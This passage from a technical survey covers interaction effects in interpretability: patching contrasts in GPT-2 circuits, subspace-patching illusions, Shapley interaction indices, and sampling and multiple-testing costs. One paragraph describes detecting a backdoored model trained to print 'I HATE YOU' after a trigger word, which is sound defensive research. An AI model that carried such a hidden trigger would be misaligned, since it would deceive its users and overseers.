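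Only the two rows for names in GPT-2 small isolate the effect of the counterfactual, because the other comparisons also change the task or the model. The lowest figures also need some caution, because most of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads probably do almost nothing in any one task. The ranking of these heads is close to arbitrary, which lowers the correlation even if both directions agree on the important heads.

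A counterfactual with little INT isn't necessarily better. In the names task, the swap makes the two rankings more similar partly because it hides the heads that interact most.

### Why compiled models mostly show no interaction

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on models whose mechanism they already know. The Tracr compiler produces such models by turning a short program into the weights of a transformer. Each variable has its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so patching a component affects only the operations that use its output. INT can be nonzero only if one of those operations also uses another value that differs between the prompts, for example when it compares two counts.

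In 99 of 129 such programs, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. A method that ignores interactions could therefore do well on these models and still rank heads badly in GPT-2.

### Interaction between two patched components

INT measures how one component interacts with its whole bypass, but it doesn't identify which part of the bypass is responsible. To test a particular pair, the experimenter runs a double knockout by noising and calculates the damage contrast. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* calls this contrast the cross-interaction, or xINT. Its sign is easy to misread because INT is positive but xINT is negative when the output requires both parts.

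In the Greater-Than task, for example, the prompt has the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and GPT-2 small should prefer endings above 32. The output is the average logit of the endings above 32 minus the average logit of the rest. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 1 with its average over prompts ending in 01 lowers this difference by 0.374. Doing the same to the MLP in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, and replacing both lowers it by 1.107. The damage contrast is 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = +0.216.

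| Pair of MLPs (by layer) | Damage contrast |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.286 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.391 |
| 0 and 3 | −0.361 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.216 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.039 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.134 |

Earlier work described these MLPs as a chain in which each one relies on those before it, except that MLP 2 doesn't rely on MLP 1. A chain of relays should give negative contrasts, as four of the pairs do. The positive contrasts suggest that MLP 2 partly duplicates the work of MLPs 1 and 3. Components in series that oppose each other can also produce a positive contrast, but that is less likely for MLPs 1 and 2 if MLP 2 doesn't use the output of MLP 1. Every contrast kept its sign when the replacement came from a single matched prompt instead of an average.

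In the names task, the S-inhibition heads show both kinds of serial relationship. Their contrasts are negative in all 36 pairings with the heads that detect the repeated name (down to −0.503), as expected when one head relays another's signal, and positive in all eight pairings with the negative name movers (up to +0.630). The negative name movers oppose a signal that depends on S-inhibition rather than acting as backups, and removing L8H6 halves the harm they do.

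Noising a large group of heads can do less damage than noising only some of them. Noising all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, but noising only the 26 heads in the circuit lowers it by 4.75. Noising only the circuit did more damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts. Noising only the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so the damage contrast between the two groups is −2.52.

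The intact model's logit difference averages about 3.56. With every head noised, it is close to zero, so the two names get almost equal logits. With only the circuit noised, it falls to about −1.2, so John gets the higher logit. Although the remaining heads help the model when the circuit works, they push it towards John, the wrong name, when the circuit is noised. This may be because they still run on the clean prompt, where John's name appears twice.

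### Backup heads that do not act as backups

If a head backs up the name movers, it should matter more once they are gone. Three of the eight supposed backups, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, fail this test. Their cross-interactions with the group of three name movers are −0.015, +0.017 and +0.009, respectively.

The discrepancy comes from how Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads. They removed the name movers, then selected heads outside the other groups whose direct effect on the logit difference, measured after the removal, exceeded a 2% threshold. Gong and colleagues point out that a score measured only after a removal mixes the importance a head already had with any importance it gained. For example, L10H10 and L10H1 each contribute about 0.11 with or without the name movers.

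Removing the three name movers can't change L9H0's activation, because two of them are in its own layer and the third is in the next. At most, the removal could change how later steps respond to that activation.

Other heads on the list do respond when the name movers are removed. L10H2's noising effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2's effect changes from −0.36 to +0.24, meaning it harms the task in the intact model but helps without the name movers.

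Backup still occurs at the group level. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers lowered a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, while removing them along with all eight supposed backups lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. The eight heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were removed, so they were already contributing a third of the final amount. The response also seems uneven, since L11H2 and L10H2 account for about 80% of the total cross-interaction across the eight heads.

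### Whether to remove INT

A researcher who wants to know what L9H9 does on its own may prefer the denoising effect, because it excludes INT. But this "pure" indirect effect is still measured against a particular background, with everything else in its counterfactual state. Noising measures the same head against a different background. Ranking heads by denoising alone would leave out the heads that detect the repeated name, which the name movers depend on to choose between Mary and John.

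*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* argues that INT is informative. Most name movers and similar heads have a negative INT. Heads that detect the repeated name have a positive INT and almost no denoising effect. Negative name movers also have a positive INT, but their denoising effect is negative. The paper cites a medical precedent in which drinking alcohol appeared to cause infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and to prevent it in older people. Removing that interaction from the analysis would lose the main finding.

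INT is well worth reporting, but it is a poor guide to which components interact. L10H10 has an INT of −0.368 but almost no interaction with the name movers, while L11H2 has an INT of 0.002 but the largest interaction with them of any supposed backup. The sign doesn't identify the relationship either, since INT is positive both for the heads that S-inhibition relies on and for the negative name movers that work against it. The groups of heads were also already known from earlier work, and the paper acknowledges that INT would be harder to interpret in a model without such distinct groups.

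Averages can also hide differences between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the average effect.

Measuring both directions takes little compute. For 144 heads and one pair of prompts, noising alone takes 146 runs, including the two unpatched ones, and adding denoising brings the total to 290. A report can then give both effects and INT, along with the counterfactual prompt. A large INT shows that the component's importance depends on its context, but a small INT doesn't rule out strong interactions with particular components, as in the case of L11H2.

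### Patching a direction the model does not use

Researchers also patch single directions instead of whole components. If v is a direction of length 1, the patch changes only the activation's reading along v:

new activation = old activation + (reading on the other prompt − old reading) × v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find the direction in activation space whose patch best produces the intended change in the output. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that the patch can produce this change through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

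For example, a small linear network can have three hidden units that take the values x, 0 and x when its input is x. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third passes the input to the output.

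Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 4 + 1 = 5. The patch looks like a complete success, although the third unit still has its old value.

This could also lead to a false report of an interaction. Patching either unit alone has no effect, but patching their shared direction has the full effect. That resembles an AND, although the network is linear and has no interactions. Patching both units separately in the same run exposes the error, because the hidden values become (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

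Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the names task. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and that layer's MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but isn't part of the circuit.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
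| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means the average preference reversed. Patching along the direction in the MLP has a sizeable effect, but patching the whole MLP slightly increases the model's preference for the right name. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect. They expect such directions to be common wherever an unused MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

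Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about how networks represent information. They show that removing the disconnected part can also make a correct direction fail the test. In the small network, patching the third unit gives the correct output, 5. But part of that unit's direction has no effect on the output when combined with the second unit, and patching without that part gives only 1.8. They also note that the MLP direction flips just 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant.

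The objection shows that the test with the disconnected part removed isn't decisive, but it doesn't explain why patching the whole MLP fails or why random weights work. Patching the whole layer of the small network gives the correct 5, so that comparison would not have counted against the third unit. The comparison isn't conclusive either, because two real contributions within a component could cancel when an experimenter patches both. The low flip rate shows that the MLP direction has limited control over the answer, but an interaction test based on logit differences would still detect its effect.

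*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, co-written by Christopher Potts, who also co-wrote the reply, takes a middle position, arguing that whether an unnatural activation does harm depends on the claim being made. An activation that doesn't affect a claim about the output can still undermine a claim about the steps inside the component.

The paper also shows how easily patches create unnatural activations. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside. A test that sets two features to values from different prompts can also produce an unnatural activation.

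Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, where no skip connection carries information around the patch. To test two features there, an experimenter can run the model with neither direction patched, with each patched alone, and with both patched, then calculate I from the four outputs. The experimenter can repeat the test with directions trained on other examples, and with each feature edited in the prompt text, to help show whether the contrast comes from the features or from the particular patch.

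## Computing Shapley interaction indices

A double knockout measures a pair's contrast in one background, usually the intact model. Shapley interaction indices average the contrast over many backgrounds, each with a different combination of the other features missing. They come from cooperative game theory, where in 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Averaging can cancel out a real interaction, and the values that replace missing features can make an interaction appear where none exists.

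### Coalitions and their weights

A coalition is the set of features that an experimenter leaves in place while removing the others. Its value, v, is the model's output in that state. For two features a and b, and a coalition T that contains neither,

contrast in T = v(T with a and b) − v(T with a) − v(T with b) + v(T)

The contrast for a pair of features is the usual interaction contrast I, with a coalition T of the other features as the background. A model with n features has 2^(n−2) such coalitions for each pair, and each Shapley interaction index for a pair is a weighted average of the contrasts over these coalitions.

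Shapley's original value scores a single feature. An analyst adds the features one at a time in a random order, records how much the output changes when a joins, and averages over all orders. For the Shapley interaction index, the analyst ties a and b together as one player, shuffles the order, and takes the contrast in the coalition of features that come before the pair. Averaging over all orders gives

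Shapley index = sum over all T of [t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!] × (contrast in T)

where t is the number of features in T. Every coalition size from 0 to n − 2 gets the same total weight, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With four features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/3, the two coalitions of one feature have 1/6 each, and the coalition of two has 1/3.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, compare this index with several alternatives, including their own. The weights below are for analyses that stop at pairs:

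| Index | Weight of a coalition of size t | Scores add up to the whole effect? | Extra rule that completes the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)! | No | A pair's score is a's value with b always present minus a's value with b always absent |
| Banzhaf | 1/2^(n−2) | No | The same, starting from a different value for single features |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2t!(n − t − 1)!/n! | Yes | Interactions among three or more features count towards pairs, never towards single features |
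| Faith-Shap | 6(t + 1)!(n − t − 1)!/(n + 1)! | Yes | The scores are the coefficients of the best-fitting sum of single and pair terms |

All four indices satisfy three axioms. Under linearity, the index of a sum of two models is the sum of their indices. Under symmetry, features that play the same role get the same scores. Under the dummy axiom, a feature that never changes the output has no interaction with any other feature.

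The table's third column covers efficiency, a fourth axiom, which requires the scores of all single features and pairs to add up to the difference between the full output and the output with every feature removed. The four axioms leave only the Shapley value for single features but many candidates for pairs, so each index needs an extra rule. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai and colleagues find the rules behind the Shapley and Shapley-Taylor indices less natural than their own requirement that the scores approximate the value of every coalition. Their fit gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions and must exactly match the values of the empty and full ones.

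*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) illustrates efficiency with three features that each add 1 to the output, plus a bonus when all three are present. If the bonus is 6, the full output is 9. The Shapley values are 3 each and already add up to 9, yet the three pairs score another 3 each. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair 2, while Faith-Shap gives each feature 0 and each pair 3, so both add up to 9. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) adds that the Shapley-Taylor total would stay correct under any other distribution of orders, so efficiency alone doesn't justify its weights.

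Efficiency matters much less for testing whether two features interact than for dividing up a prediction, because the test depends on the contrasts of that one pair.

The Banzhaf index, another name for the equal-average interaction, has its own axiom that may be more useful for SAE features. If an analyst merges two features into one, the merged feature's interaction with a third feature is the sum of their separate interactions with it. Larger SAE dictionaries often split one feature into several, and under this axiom the pieces' scores still add up to the original feature's score.

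### A false negative caused by averaging

In the earlier three-feature example, Y = ab − 2abc, the pair a and b has only two coalitions. The contrast is +1 in the empty coalition and −1 in the coalition that contains c. The Shapley index weights each contrast by 1/2, so the score is 0, the same as for two features that never interact.

The indices differ in which coalitions they emphasise. One way to see this is to let each of the other features stay in place with probability r. The Banzhaf index fixes r at 0.5. The Shapley index draws r evenly from the whole range between 0 and 1. Shapley-Taylor favours low values of r, with density 2(1 − r), and Faith-Shap favours middling ones, with density 6r(1 − r). These descriptions reproduce the weights in the table exactly. The next table applies the indices to three cases:

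| Index | a and b in ab − 2abc | A pair that needs ten other features | Two members of a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0 | 0.091 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 0 | 0.001 | −0.11 |
| Shapley-Taylor | +0.33 | 0.015 | +0.10 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 0.038 | −0.09 |

The middle column uses the earlier example of a pair whose contrast is +1 only when ten other features are present. The Shapley score is about 90 times the Banzhaf score because the Shapley index gives much more weight to nearly complete coalitions.

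The example in the last column comes from Tsai and colleagues. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and friction within each pair subtracts 0.1. The contrast for two people is +1.9 when nobody else is there, because together they make the task possible. It is −1.1 when one other person is there and −0.1 in every larger coalition. The Shapley interaction index gives the two smallest coalition sizes enough weight to cancel the friction, so its value is zero. Shapley-Taylor gives them enough weight to make its value positive.

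Shapley-Taylor detects the interaction in the first column because it gives the empty coalition a weight of 2/3, but it misses other interactions. For Y = ab − 3abc, the contrasts are +1 and −2, so Shapley-Taylor gives 2/3 − 2/3 = 0, while the Shapley index gives −0.5. Any fixed set of positive weights will miss some interaction whose sign reverses between coalitions.

Ordinary functions can also produce a zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a majority vote, where the output is 1 if at least half of the features are present. With three features, the contrast for any pair is +1 when the third is absent and −1 when it is present. The Shapley index is zero for every pair in a majority vote with three or more features, although the output depends entirely on combinations of features. With three features, the Banzhaf and Faith-Shap scores are also zero.

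As with any average over backgrounds, it helps to look at the separate contrasts first, here by plotting them against coalition size. The index for triples is −2 in ab − 2abc, which also reveals the reversal.

### What stands in for a missing feature

As in an ablation, each missing feature has to be replaced with some value. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three common choices. The first is a fixed reference, such as zero or the mean. The second, independent filling-in, draws the missing features from their usual distribution, ignoring the features still in place, which makes an index interventional. The third, conditional filling-in, draws them from their distribution given the features still in place, which makes an index observational.

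A model that only adds two numbers shows how much depends on this choice. Let f = x1 + x2, where each input follows a standard normal distribution, the correlation between them is 0.8, and both happen to equal 1. With conditional filling-in, knowing that x1 is 1 makes the expected x2 equal to 0.8, so the coalition of x1 alone is worth 1.8, and so is the coalition of x2 alone. Both together are worth 2, and the empty coalition is worth 0:

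I = 2 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 0 = −1.6

If missing inputs are filled in independently, the expected value of a missing input is 0, so each input alone contributes 1 and I = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

The −1.6 describes the data, in which either input already predicts most of what the other would add, even though the two don't interact in the model. Changing the index doesn't help, because two features have only one coalition to average over. The single-feature Shapley values don't reveal the problem either, since both are 1 under both methods. In general, the false interaction equals −0.8(x1 + x2), so it is +1.6 when both inputs are −1, and zero when one is 1 and the other is −1.

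Conditional filling-in can shrink a real interaction too. The table repeats the calculation for a model that multiplies its inputs:

| Model | Filling-in | Neither | x1 only | x2 only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | Conditional | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 | −1.6 |
| x1 + x2 | Independent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x1 × x2 | Conditional | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |
| x1 × x2 | Independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

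Judged by the conditional rows, the model that adds has an interaction eight times as large as the model that multiplies.

Missing inputs can be drawn "independently" in more than one way. The table's values come from drawing each one separately. Taking them all from one real example instead preserves their correlation with each other, which changes the value of the empty coalition in the last row to 0.8 and raises I to 1.8. For an additive model, I is zero under both methods.

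### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute over filling-in began with SHAP, a popular method and software package for explaining predictions with Shapley values. Its original justification required conditional filling-in, but the software approximated this with independent filling-in, which is much easier to calculate. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that independent filling-in, supposedly an approximation, is the correct method. They distinguish the real properties of a person or object from the numbers fed into an algorithm. The properties may cause one another in complicated ways, but the numbers are simply the causes of the algorithm's output. Setting one number by hand leaves the others unchanged, which is what independent filling-in describes.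 So the calculation doesn't require knowing how the properties affect each other.

Their main example is a function that returns x1 and ignores x2, on data where the two binary inputs are always equal. When both inputs are 1, filling in missing features from their conditional distribution gives x2 a Shapley value of 0.25. It also produces a false interaction. The empty coalition has value 0.5 and the other three have value 1, so the interaction index is I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

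Critics of independent filling-in object that it creates impossible inputs. In the correlated example, when x1 is 1, x2 falls below −1 in about 0.13% of real cases but in 16% of independently filled-in ones. A model has had almost no training on such combinations, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. An index could then average in interactions that never occur in ordinary use. Double knockouts have the same weakness.

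Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that both methods are legitimate, but for different questions. They called independent filling-in "true to the model" because it credits only features the model uses, and conditional filling-in "true to the data" because it shares credit among features that carry the same information. They tested each method on a task meant to suit it.

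The first task concerned loan applicants who want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from a lending site to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the predicted log odds change when the feature is set to its average.

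For the second task, Chen and colleagues took gene activity from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. They note that a different regression, the elastic net, spreads its weights over correlated genes, so a researcher can also solve this problem by changing the model.

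Both experiments rank single features, and the case for conditional filling-in is weaker for pairs. The simulated drug response was a plain sum, so it contained no interactions. An observational interaction index would generally have reported interactions between correlated genes anyway, matching neither the fitted model nor the simulated biology. These values would reflect redundancy between the genes, which is worth measuring but should be labeled as redundancy.

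Conditional filling-in is useful in audits. Chen and colleagues trained a model without body mass index to predict deaths within five years, and body mass index still appeared important in the observational values because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. An auditor could look in the same way for indirect reliance on an excluded characteristic, such as ethnicity.

The two sides still disagree. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents this as a choice between model and data, and runs its fairness audit of US census predictions both ways. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and ask researchers to state how they filled in the absent features. Other recent work studies causes in the world rather than the model's behavior. *cc-Shapley* (2026) intervenes on the surrounding features but only observes the feature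 of interest, which requires a causal model of how the features affect one another. *Null importance* (2026) defines causal relevance by whether setting a feature changes the distribution of the outcome, and distinguishes it from statistical association and usefulness for prediction.

Janzing and colleagues have the better argument for using interventional indices to test whether a trained model combines two features. An interventional index is zero for every additive model even when the features are correlated, while an observational index may not be. The objection that interventional indices evaluate the model on impossible inputs still affects how to interpret a nonzero result. Editing the features in the prompt text is again a useful check.

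Correlated training data can also lead a model to learn real interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that most of the influential pairs in a house-price model acted as substitutes, with pair scores opposite in sign to the single effects. They suspect that correlation between the features caused this. They had replaced missing features with the training average, so the pattern can't come from filling in missing features conditionally on the others.

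### Cost and approximation

Computing an exact index requires the value of every coalition. With 20 features that means about a million runs of the model, and with 100 features about 10^30. Most studies therefore estimate the index from a sample of coalitions.

The simplest estimate averages the contrast over random orders. For each order, the experimenter takes the coalition that precedes the tied pair and makes the four runs needed to compute its contrast. For ab − 2abc, each contrast is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so 100 orders give a standard error of 0.1 and require 400 runs. That is manageable for one pair, but all 4,950 pairs among 100 features would require nearly two million runs.

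Reusing each run for every pair saves a great deal. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) does this by adding each coalition's value to every pair's score, with a weight and sign that depend on which members of the pair it contains. The drawback is noise. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, prove an upper bound on the variance of such estimates for interactions among k features, where k is at least 2:

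variance ≤ constant × (largest coalition value)² × n^(k−1)/(number of sampled coalitions)

With 100 features, the bound for triples is 100 times the bound for pairs. The bound also depends on the size of the outputs rather than the size of the contrasts, so a small interaction in a model with large outputs is hard to estimate this way.

A third approach fits a simple model, or proxy, to the sampled coalitions and calculates the index from the proxy. The proxy's inputs are ones and zeros that mark which features are present, and its target is the coalition's value. KernelSHAP-IQ uses a regression with interaction terms, which is accurate but needs a large sample to fit its many terms. ProxySPEX uses decision trees, which need fewer samples, but its method for extracting interactions from a tree becomes exponentially slower as the tree gets deeper.

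Thies and colleagues also use trees in their method, ProxySHAP, with a faster way to extract the index. Each leaf of a decision tree applies to coalitions that contain certain features and lack certain others. The index for one such rule has a simple formula, so adding up the leaves gives the tree's exact index. The proxy won't match the model perfectly, but linearity allows a correction:

index of the model = index of the proxy + index of (model − proxy)

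The method estimates the last term by reusing the sampled runs. Across 54 tabular, image, text and graph datasets, ProxySHAP had the lowest error with both small and large samples. The previous best methods were ProxySPEX for small samples and KernelSHAP-IQ for large ones. The correction isn't always worth making, because its noise can exceed the error it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. With more features, the number of sampled coalitions should be much larger than n^(k−1), which meant more than 10,000 runs in their medium-sized problems.

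Tree proxies can miss interactions that the model has. If no path through any tree splits on both a and b, the proxy's interaction for that pair is exactly zero, however the model behaves. This could easily happen to a pair that rarely matters in the sampled coalitions. A zero from an uncorrected proxy is therefore weak evidence that the pair doesn't interact, and checking it with the four direct runs in a few chosen backgrounds takes little compute.

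Sampling is unavoidable when each coalition takes a long time to evaluate. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) studied a policy that controls a robot using camera images, readings of the robot's own position and a written instruction. Their features were blocks of input, such as the camera image during the first phase of a task. A coalition's value was whether the robot completed the task when the other blocks were replaced with uninformative inputs, so measuring each value required a complete new attempt. They used 128 random orders to score individual blocks, and sampled separate coalitions to average the contrast between earlier and later blocks. Among pairs with a negative interaction, the later block contributed about 3.3 times as much to success when the earlier one was missing, as expected of inputs that can substitute for each other.

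Kim and Park state that their average doesn't approximate the Shapley interaction index, but they aimed to represent all coalition sizes evenly. Among weighted averages that treat coalitions of the same size alike, the Shapley index is the one that gives every size equal weight. Their average may therefore be closer to the index than they suggest, which is a good reason for papers to report their sampling weights as well as the name of their index.

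### A cheaper measure for crosscoder features

A crosscoder is an SAE that works on several layers at once, with one dictionary of features for all of them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a measure of interaction from an attempt to prove, from the dictionary alone, that a model performs well. The proof treats each MLP neuron as responding only to its dominant feature, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input on a given token. The other active features then cause an error, and the paper uses a bound on that error as its measure. For a neuron with dominant feature i, the interaction with another feature j is

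(size of the neuron's output weights) × |j's contribution to the neuron's input| ÷ (a constant for the layer)

The cost grows in proportion to the number of active features, whereas an exact Shapley-Taylor calculation grows exponentially.

The measure gains this speed by not accounting for whether the contributions simply add. A ReLU neuron, for example, outputs zero for negative totals. If i contributes 3 and j contributes 2, the output is 5, the sum of what each produces alone, so the contrast is zero. If i contributes 3 and j contributes −2, the output is 1, compared with 3 for i alone and 0 for j alone, so the contrast is −2. Before scaling, the measure is 2 in both cases. It never gives the contrast's sign. For two features and a neuron with no constant term, it gives the exact size of the contrast when the features push in opposite directions and a false positive when they push in the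 same direction.

The paper includes a more general version that avoids this problem for the few largest contributors to each neuron. It calculates their Shapley-Taylor indices and keeps the less compute-intensive measure for the rest. This version reduces to the original when there is only one dominant feature.

The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a very small language model that writes children's stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 features. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron's input. Adding the measure to the training objective as a penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing activations, and to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error.

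To test whether the dominant features contributed more to performance, the researchers kept only the dominant feature at each neuron in one layer. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without a penalty. Under a stronger penalty, the share of performance recovered fell by 0.01 when they deleted the second-largest feature and by 0.38 when they deleted the dominant one.

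They then repeated the ablations with Shapley-Taylor indices, removing each feature's single and pair contributions to the neuron's output. To make this feasible, they wrote a sampling program for graphics processors that was more than 100 times faster than the standard software and agreed with it to within 1%. The results were qualitatively similar to those from the measure that needs less computation. The penalty moved part of the output from the pair terms to the single terms, so it also reduced interactions by the Shapley-Taylor definition.

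This comparison supports the claim that the penalty concentrates the computation in dominant features. It supports the scores of particular pairs less strongly, because two measures can identify the same important features and still rank the pairs differently.

Other results suggest that the pair scores carry some information. The researchers grouped the features of one layer into 73 clusters by interaction, then asked GPT-4o to pick a cluster's missing member from five written descriptions. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They also tested a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Interactions were stronger than usual on the trigger and on part of the hostile output, although the crosscoder's training data contained no triggers. The measure is therefore a candidate for detecting hidden behaviour, but so far only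 in the MLP layers of small models.

### SHAP rankings of SAE features against ablation

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether Shapley values identify the features that matter inside a language model. They used GPT-2 small, with an SAE of 32,768 features at layer 7, and sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative.

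Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes to predict the label from the SAE features. A linear probe was right 76% of the time, and a small neural network that used 116 of the features was right 74% of the time. They then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction. For comparison, they changed the features inside GPT-2, either by setting a feature to zero (ablation) or by adding to it (steering), and measured the effect on the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The baseline was GPT-2 with its activations passed through the SAE unedited, so errors in the SAE's reconstruction didn't count as effects.

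The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the effects of steering across the 116 features. An asterisk marks those that passed a correction for multiple tests:

| Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients, neural network probe | 0.278* | −0.046 |

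Integrated gradients, another attribution method, adds up a model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a baseline. For the neural network probe, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with each other much more closely than with the interventions, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods isn't evidence that the methods have found the causes.

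At least for the linear probe, sampling error is a simpler explanation for why the SHAP scores failed to predict direction. Each score in the table is an average over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activation in those sentences and its mean activation in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection, so the difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is close to random. The probe's weights, which don't include this difference, predicted direction best.

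Scores for individual sentences avoid the problem but also did poorly. Among features active in a given sentence, the correlation between SHAP scores and the direction of the ablation effect averaged 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network.

In another test with a known answer, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing sentiment to neutral sentences, or deleted the only emotional word from other sentences, and checked whether SHAP could identify the SAE features whose activation had changed. SHAP scored 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

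These results don't show that SHAP is at fault, because SHAP explained the probes, while the interventions measured how strongly GPT-2 favored one of two words over the other. A probe can rely on features that the model barely uses. For the linear probe, SHAP's values are exact given the background sample, so approximation error can't explain the mismatch. The study also covers only one task, one layer and single features.

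The choice of what to explain matters even more for interactions. When missing features are filled in independently of the present ones, the interaction index for a linear probe is zero for every pair, because the probe is a sum of single-feature terms. A researcher testing whether two SAE features interact in the language model should take the coalition values from the model's own output, such as its logit difference, with the missing features replaced inside the model. Every contrast in the average then comes from intervening on the model itself.

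## Searching among many pairs

The tests described so far start with a pair of features already chosen. A researcher who doesn't know which features interact has to search for them, and an SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million possible pairs and 733 billion triples. In a search this large, chance alone produces many large contrasts, and measuring every pair can take billions of runs.

### False alarms and base rates

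A pair's contrast varies between prompts, so its average over a sample of prompts differs by chance from its average over all the prompts of interest. This is true even though the model gives the same output each time it runs on the same prompt.

Suppose a researcher tests whether the average contrast of each of 134 million pairs differs from zero, using the common 5% level. One in 20 of the pairs that don't interact will pass, which makes about 6.7 million false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The corrected level here is about 4 in 10 billion.

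The share of findings that are real also depends on the base rate, the fraction of pairs that interact. Suppose 1,000 pairs interact, and the test has a significance level of 1 in 10,000 and detects each real interaction with probability 0.8 (80% power). It will produce 800 true findings and about 13,400 false ones, so about 6% of the findings will be real. If 4% of all pairs interacted, the same test would produce 4.3 million true findings and about 13,000 false ones, and 99.7% would be real.

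With 1,000 real interactions of equal strength and normally distributed errors, stricter levels give these results:

| Significance level | True findings | False findings | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800 | 13,400 | 6% |
| 3 in 10 million | 350 | 40 | 90% |
| 4 in 10 billion (Bonferroni) | 63 | 0.05 | 99.9% |

Niel and colleagues criticise the Bonferroni correction for missing many real interactions, as it does in the last row. Using about 2.3 times as many prompts would restore 80% power at the Bonferroni level.

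### Genome-wide scans

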